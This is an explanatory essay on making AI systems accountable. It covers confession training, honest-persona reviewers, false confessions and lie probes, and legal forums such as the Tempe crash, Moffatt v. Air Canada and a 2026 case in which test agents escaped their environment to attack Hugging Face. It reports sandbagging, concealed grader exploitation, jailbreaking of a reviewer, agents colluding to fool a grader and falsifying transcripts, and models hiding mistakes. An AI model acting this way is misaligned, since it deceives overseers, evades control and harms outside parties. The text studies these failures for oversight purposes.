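In January 2026, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. In runs where the model had definitely misbehaved, they counted a confession as complete only if it named the behaviour and acknowledged that the answer had failed an objective because of it. A confession didn't count if the model only mentioned the behaviour among its doubts or was unsure whether it had happened. After training, complete confessions were more common and expressions of uncertainty were rarer. Little changed in runs without misbehaviour, because the model was already mostly right before training.

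Training may have made the model only more thorough, not more honest. OpenAI found that nearly all the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Its researchers found no deliberate omissions in the untrained model's missed confessions either. To test honesty, they would have to start with a model that lies in its confessions and see whether training stops the lying.

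Complete confessions became rarer in one evaluation, which tested sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. The model read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, and sometimes gave wrong answers to stay below that score. When Barak and colleagues read the missed confessions, they found that most were borderline cases in which the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it did so to avoid the threshold. An investigator would need that reason, because a model can also give wrong answers on a hard test by mistake.

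Barak and colleagues also gave confessions to a monitor in some of Guan and colleagues' tests of written reasoning. The monitor did worse with a confession than with the reasoning in many cases, though in others the confession improved its score. The comparison wasn't entirely fair to confessions, because many of the tests measure whether a hint influenced an answer, and a model asked about broken instructions may have no reason to mention a hint. Confessions also worked when the model answered without writing any reasoning, which is an advantage now that models can do more without it.

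Written reasoning can reveal a problem that nobody anticipated, but a confession may miss one because its format is fixed. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might answer every question honestly and still leave out a fault that no one asked about. For example, the agent that added a student discount also edited the shop's price settings. Its confession would cover that edit only if the model listed leaving the settings alone as an unstated instruction.

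### Training on admitted mistakes

Another approach is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) uses it to teach models to admit when their previous answer to a simple factual question was wrong. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained this way also became more willing to admit hidden objectives in adversarial tests, although the training had covered only factual mistakes.

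The models learned to give false answers half the time and to report honestly on them afterwards. In a follow-up that left out the false answers, training on honest reports had almost no effect, because the original model already reported its mistakes honestly every time.

Researchers at Anthropic found that a similar method helped when models were dishonest to begin with. It raised average honesty from 27% to 52% across five kinds of test, three of which used models that the researchers had trained to lie. They also tried training models to reserve one marked section of their output for honest statements. None of these attempts worked better than making the model's ordinary answers more honest and then asking it for an honest response. This is some evidence that a separate confession is unnecessary, although OpenAI's training differed in several ways.

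Prompting a model for a separate report takes much less work than training it to write one. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) studies reports that a model writes alongside its answers when prompted. The reports tended to match the answers, so a reader who doubts an answer gains little from the extra report.

### A separate honest persona

Confession training changes the same network that writes the answers, so it could also affect the answers. Dietz and colleagues avoid this by putting the reviewer in an adapter, a small set of extra weights. They keep the adapter off while the model answers, then switch it on and ask the resulting "honest persona" to review the answer, explain its judgement and finish with "pass" or "fail".

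To create training examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote each task with two sets of instructions, one neutral and one that encouraged a particular fault. For an essay review, the second set might tell the model to avoid upsetting the author. The model being trained answered under one set, and Claude reviewed the answer with access to both. Dietz and colleagues wanted the reviews to contain information that an outsider couldn't get from the answer. Otherwise, the persona could learn to imitate an outside reviewer without using any information from inside the model. The same concern applies to OpenAI's confessions, because their grader sees only the request, the answer and the confession.

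The main test used a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented preferences of its graders, such as a liking for population figures in brackets after country names, and never to admit doing so. Half of the responses in the test showed this behaviour.

| Reviewer | Exploiting responses failed | Clean responses passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered model without the persona | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
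| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Altered model with the best persona | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

Dietz and colleagues emphasise the contrast between 96% and roughly 0%, but those numbers measure different things. The altered model's average was 50%, because a reviewer that passes everything is right about all the clean responses. Its training also made the 0% inevitable. The ordinary Llama is a more useful comparison, and it caught nearly half of the exploiting responses from the text alone. It hadn't had the persona's training as a reviewer, which may account for some of the remaining gap. Still, the persona's reviews often named the invented preferences, which an outsider could not have known about.

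One result counts against the idea that the persona observes how the model produced its answer. In some versions, the adapter stayed off while the model processed the conversation, so the persona worked from the same internal states as the original answer. These versions averaged only 85% and 87%. The best-performing versions instead processed the whole conversation again with the adapter on, which changed those states. They may have succeeded mainly by drawing on what the altered model had learned in training.

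In tests on smaller models, the persona was also very bad at detecting made-up statistics unless its training had included them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a number without internally representing it as false, which would leave the persona nothing to report. Similarly, when OpenAI's model failed to confess, it was often because it hadn't detected its mistake.

Someone can also attack the persona directly. An automated attacker needed about four attempts on average to make it pass a harmful answer. Adding "I note I am being jailbroken" to the review prompt protected one model through 50 attempts, but similar changes didn't help another.

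### Confessing to things that never happened

Models can also make false confessions. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, asked an ordinary copy of Llama-3.3-70B about its objectives and training. Four of its 22 yes-or-no answers were false confessions. For example, it said it had a "hidden objective", but also that it had no "secret objective". An altered version that did have a hidden objective denied having any secret objective, then confessed to a secret objective to take over the world.

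Cooney and colleagues also asked ordinary models 40 questions about each of four behaviours that the models had not been trained to show, such as inventing citations or promoting themselves. Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, depending on the behaviour, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two newer Qwen models. On 11 questions about sandbagging, Llama-3.3-70B made three false confessions, the smaller Llama-3.1-8B made six, and three other models made none.

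The problem therefore varies by model, so anyone using confessions needs to measure it first. These results also bear on Dietz and colleagues' work, which used an altered Llama-3.3-70B. When they asked its persona to talk about itself, with no answer to review, it often admitted to exploiting its graders and sometimes listed the methods. A list that matches the model's training is good evidence, but a plain "yes" to having a hidden objective is weak evidence because an ordinary Llama gives the same answer.

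Even a low rate of false confessions is a burden when real misconduct is rare, as with the false alarms of Gilpin's driving monitors. If only 1% of a model's responses were bad, the best persona would produce nearly five false confessions for every correct one. An investigator can reduce the burden by acting only on confessions that the log or other evidence confirms.

Denials are harder to check. Cooney and colleagues tested a probe that reads a model's activations while the model answers "did you lie?" They scored it by averaging the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it cleared, so guessing would score 0.5. The probe's median score was 0.81 when a prompt had told the model to lie, but 0.65 for models trained to conceal something. They conclude that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

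### Use in released models

OpenAI described confessions as a proof of concept, and it is unclear whether any released model uses them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't mention them in its sections on alignment training and deception, but it does report that GPT-6 Astra behaved more honestly than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In coding tasks chosen to provoke false reports, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. When a search tool was unavailable, it failed to say so ten times as often.

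These results concern the models' ordinary answers, so they don't show whether confessions work. Some such method is still needed. Two weeks after the system card appeared, OpenAI disclosed six cases of its models hiding mistakes or making up data (Constantin, 2026, *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*). To measure the effect of confessions in a released model, OpenAI could use logs to identify failures in everyday work and publish the share that the model confessed.

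## Bringing an account before someone who can act on it

A confession or a corrected diagnosis changes little until it reaches somebody with the authority to act on it. In *Self-Explanation and Self-Driving*, a talk from the period of the thesis under Sussman, Gilpin proposed that a self-driving car should be able to tell a coherent story that justifies its actions. People should be able to challenge that story in an adversary proceeding, such as a trial, where each side looks for faults in the other's case. If the story is inadequate or inappropriate, somebody should correct or disable the machine.

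This gives the forum in Bovens's definition a way to act, but the consequences fall on the machine. Disabling a car may prevent another crash, but it doesn't compensate anyone or establish whether the company that built the car was careless. In the same talk, Gilpin asked who was at fault in the Tempe crash and listed errors by the safety driver, the pedestrian and the vehicle, with no separate entry for the company. A court would have to consider the company separately, because a car can't pay damages.

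### Reasons, records and power

People usually want to know why someone did something before deciding how much to blame them. A driver who swerved to avoid a child deserves different treatment from one who swerved while texting, even if both hit the same parked car. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) argues that with machines, too, understanding why a system acted is crucial for deciding who is liable.

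*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) proposes holding AI systems, for now, to a standard similar to the one the law applies to people. The law tends to require an explanation only when a decision affected someone else, knowing about a mistake would be useful, and there is some reason to suspect one. An explanation should show the forum which factors mattered most, whether changing one of them would have changed the outcome, or why two similar cases ended differently, but it doesn't have to trace every calculation.

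They also considered mathematical proof and statistics as alternatives to explanation. A developer can sometimes prove that a system will always behave in a certain way, but only if someone can state the requirement exactly. Statistics can show how a system performs over many cases. They might show that a lender rejects more women than men with similar finances, but they couldn't show whether the lender had judged one woman's application correctly. An explanation is most useful in single cases like hers, and where nobody wrote down the requirement in advance.

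Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) wanted evidence that a sceptic could verify without trusting anyone's explanation. In *Accountable Algorithms*, they argued that publishing a program's source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. They aimed instead to prove that an organisation had applied the same rule to everyone and had chosen the rule before seeing the cases. Suppose a tax office uses a secret formula to decide whom to audit:

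1. The office publishes a cryptographic commitment to the formula. This works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can read the formula from it, and the office can't swap the formula later without being caught.
2. The office applies the formula to each taxpayer.
3. For each decision, the office publishes a zero-knowledge proof. This proves mathematically that the decision came from the committed formula, without revealing the formula.

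A taxpayer can then use the proof to confirm that the office followed its own formula, without learning how to avoid an audit. But the office could also prove that it followed an unfair formula, so someone with access to the formula still has to review it. This kind of proof could also show which language model produced an output, but not whether the output was sensible.

With agents, it can also be hard to tell who was acting. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan, Ezell and colleagues proposed identifiers that show which agent is taking part in an interaction, along with real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier might have settled whether the agent sent the fourth email in Zhao's example, which came from the agent's account. Chan and colleagues also warned that collecting so much information could threaten users' privacy and concentrate power in the companies that hold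 it.

Better evidence doesn't help much if nobody has to respond to it. Ananny and Crawford (2018) make this point in *Seeing without Knowing*, which lists ten limits of transparency. If a powerful organisation feels no shame and faces no penalty, revealing what it did may only make the public more cynical. An organisation can also release so much material that readers can't find the important part.

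*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human operator can take the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes and paid less attention to how automation had left them poorly prepared to take over. A detailed record can make this problem worse if it covers the operator more closely than the machine or the company.

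### Who answered for the Tempe crash

Investigators had unusually good evidence about the Tempe crash, including the car's data, video of the operator and records from her phone. In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor who reviewed the case found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

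Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests in the state within days, and Uber settled privately with the victim's husband and daughter. But the settlement and the guilty plea kept both cases from going to a trial where lawyers could question Uber's managers about their decisions.

The NTSB found that Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one some months before the crash. Supervisors could review video of the operators but rarely did. Engineers had also chosen to delay emergency braking by one second. To judge Uber's conduct, a forum would need to know why people at Uber made these choices, and no explanation from the car's software could provide those reasons.

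The outcome fits Elish's description, since the only person convicted was the one sitting in the car. Vasquez was partly to blame, because her phone had distracted her and an operator watching the road might have prevented the death. But her employer had given her the tedious job of watching a machine that usually worked, and had done little to check that she was doing it.

A civil court could not fully use the best account of the crash. American law bars the NTSB's own conclusions from evidence in lawsuits for damages, although lawyers can use its investigators' factual reports. The rule keeps safety investigations separate from disputes over money, which may make witnesses more willing to talk. It also means that a forum that is very good at finding causes may have no power to punish anyone.

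### An airline's chatbot

A customer with much less evidence did better against an airline. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, but it linked to a page stating that the airline would not consider applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two flights, applied for the reduced rate, and spent months trying to get a partial refund.

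*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. The main evidence of what the airline's chatbot had written was Moffatt's screenshot. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and nobody explained why it had given the wrong answer.

The tribunal didn't need that explanation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care and had negligently made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money. The screenshot and the airline's webpage were enough to show that the statement was misleading. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible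 for everything on its website.

An explanation could still have helped Air Canada. Negligence depended on whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so testing records might have supported its defence. The decision mentions no such records.

Missing evidence also hurt the airline. Moffatt reported hearing from an Air Canada employee that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. Air Canada denied the claim in general terms but never produced the actual fare, although it was in the best position to do so. Rivers therefore drew an adverse inference, which means assuming that a party withheld evidence because the evidence would not support its case. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record is missing. Here, the tribunal placed it on the party that could have supplied the record and gave no good reason for failing to.

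Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the facts were simple. Moffatt had also kept a screenshot. Without it, Air Canada might have controlled the only exact record of the conversation.

### Who held the evidence on the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test at OpenAI left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI didn't know about the attack until a week later. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and admitted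 this publicly the following day.

Hugging Face, the victim, therefore had the first useful record. It published a technical account on 29 July with evidence from its own systems. OpenAI's report followed on 26 August. Forlini found OpenAI's report less technical and noted that it left out the prompt OpenAI had given the agents.

OpenAI held the agents' transcripts, and outsiders could see them only by arrangement. The company invited METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices.

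In that time, METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It concluded that the agents already had a way to produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated grader worked so that they could fool it. News coverage had generally described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers. METR based its conclusion on the agents' written reasoning together with their messages and actions, which is stronger evidence than an explanation a model gives when asked afterwards.

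METR also tested whether its evidence was complete. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI provided a broader, overlapping set of 1,196. METR then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Some agents had also falsified parts of their own transcripts. METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out changes it had failed to detect.

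METR had separately published a list of what independent investigators need, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises. Its own access fell short of that list:

| What investigators need | What METR had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up about 5% of the agents, but not the research model behind the other 95% |
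| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing a small amount of activity |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Nothing, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

METR couldn't run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. Gilpin's proposal could also leave investigators without a model to run, because its two remedies for an inadequate account are correcting the machine and disabling it. Disabling a dangerous model is sensible, but investigators can test a model's stated reasons only by running it again under changed conditions. A forum that orders a company to disable a model should also require the company to keep a copy that investigators can use safely.

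OpenAI had a lot of control over the investigation. It set the dates that METR could examine, could remove any non-public information from the published report, and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR believed it had noted every important redaction in the text. It took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that wanting companies to stay willing to invite investigators had influenced some of its drafting, but it stood by its conclusions.

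METR also had far too much text to read, so it gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR caught the model making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. METR noticed no lies but was not confident that it would have detected them. These problems weaken the report's anecdotes more than its basic finding that a large group of agents cooperated in the attack.

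The agreed scope also excluded the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation, and its plans to prevent another incident. METR could therefore explain a lot about the agents but much less about the company. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, wanted neutral investigators to have the kind of access given to the NTSB, which can demand evidence by law and decides for itself what to publish.

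### Who can make OpenAI answer

Several bodies have since tried to get more information from OpenAI, and their powers differ. Greg Casar, a member of the House of Representatives, asked for the logs. In a second letter, his office called OpenAI's response insufficient and complained that the company had not released the logs. A single member of Congress can't force a company to hand over evidence, but a committee can issue a subpoena.

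Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation in September. TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* reports that he sent OpenAI 16 questions to answer by 1 October. According to CyberScoop, Hawley also accused OpenAI of withholding important details from its technical report. Senator Richard Blumenthal asked separately about the restrictions on independent investigators. *US states' scrutiny of OpenAI follows mounting concerns over Hugging Face hack* (Whitford, 2026) describes a separate inquiry by 15 state attorneys general.

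The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that OpenAI considers the suit without merit. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes a state law, in force since January, under which a defendant can't argue that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". Air Canada's argument about its chatbot would probably fail under such a rule too.

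The law rules out one excuse but doesn't decide the case. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" gained access to Hugging Face's computers or caused others to, so the court may have to consider what people at OpenAI knew and when. The agents' transcripts can't show this by themselves. Internal alerts, messages between employees and records of who read them would be better evidence, and a plaintiff can ask a court to order their disclosure.

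The European Commission's AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI in October, and also to Anthropic, whose model had attacked three organisations during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the office did so after judging the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a company for an incomplete or misleading reply, whereas METR could only ask for information.

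*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations. Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc wrote that the investigations could open in December or be delayed until January, and that fines could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

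But the Commission may not have jurisdiction, because the AI Act exempts research and both companies were testing models when the incidents happened. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks, but legal experts have questioned this. If the exemption applies, the Commission could be unable to use its powers, which are some of the strongest of any forum, even if the evidence is good.

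### Rights to an explanation in European law

Someone whose loan application a computer has rejected usually can't attract attention to their questions the way Hugging Face and the American senators could, so European law gives individuals some rights to an explanation.

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person can ask an organisation to explain a decision it made using the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, and they must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

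The duty to explain the system's role falls on the organisation using it, which may have bought the system and know little about how it works. The article doesn't require anyone to test whether the explanation is faithful, and it doesn't give the person a right to see the logs that Article 12 requires. It also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right to an explanation.

One such law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check.

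The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit company had actually applied. The customer must be able to understand which personal data the company used and how. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to the test that Doshi-Velez and colleagues had proposed.

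Companies often object that such an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Under the ruling, they must then give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. This is valuable because someone independent can examine material the customer can't.

But the ruling doesn't give the customer a way to check the answer. If the company replies that a higher income would have changed the result, the customer can't rerun the credit check to confirm it. A regulator could, but the ruling doesn't require one to. The GDPR right also mainly covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so a company may try to avoid it by having an employee approve each result.

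Neither right would have been much use in the cases above, because a chatbot's mistaken advice, a car crash and an attack on another company's computers are not decisions about credit or employment.

### Whether people can use the accounts they get

A right to an explanation helps only if people can tell a good one from a bad one, and an old experiment suggests that they don't always try. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, had someone ask to go ahead of people who were about to use a photocopier. Some requests came with a real reason, "because I'm in a rush". Others came with an empty one, "because I have to make copies", which was obvious. The table shows how many people agreed:

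| Request | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| To copy 5 pages | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| To copy 20 pages | 24% | 24% | 42% |

For a small favour, the empty reason worked as well as the real one, but for a larger favour it worked no better than giving no reason. People seem to have paid attention to the reason only when agreeing would inconvenience them. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) later tested empty explanations in a recommendation system and found that they produced about as much trust as real ones.

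Accounts from AI agents are much longer, so they contain more evidence to check, but a reader can also overlook more of it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with an agent that browses the web. In the first, the agent's log for a food order listed three items in the basket. The participant believed the log, although the basket contained only two.

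In the second study, participants judged the agent's answers using different summaries of its work. They identified 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. The tasks also differed between the summaries, which may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. Jacovi and Goldberg warn about this mistake of taking a plausible account for a correct one.

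For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the list of requirements and assumptions to the agent's ordinary log, with links to the evidence for each item. Twelve people judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and half the answers were wrong. Some of the counts below follow from the percentages and averages in the paper:

| | Old display | New display |
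|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, out of 48 | 35 (73%) | 37 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught, out of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display saved time, but people caught no more wrong answers with it. Accuracy rose slightly because people rejected two fewer correct answers. Their confidence rose most when they were mistaken. The study was too small to rule out a real improvement in accuracy, but it gives developers a good reason to measure errors as well as ask users whether they like an explanation.

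The display also repeated the agent's mistakes. If the agent wrongly logged a requirement as met, the display put a green tick beside that requirement. A display that checked each requirement against an independent record might do better.

Programmers can be overconfident too. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people work with a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Some faults were silent, meaning the code still passed the automatic checks. Participants were told in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions, but they still caught and fixed only 28 of 71 silent faults. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers did better than beginners, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

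Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed one. Some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the code, so the difference doesn't prove that longer inspection would have caught more faults.

An obvious failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a task in which the checks had failed, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Although these numbers are small, people seem to need a specific reason to be suspicious at the right moment. In an adversary proceeding, the other side has an incentive to supply that reason by looking for the fault and pointing it out. Neither study tested whether reviewers catch more errors when someone is arguing against the agent's account.
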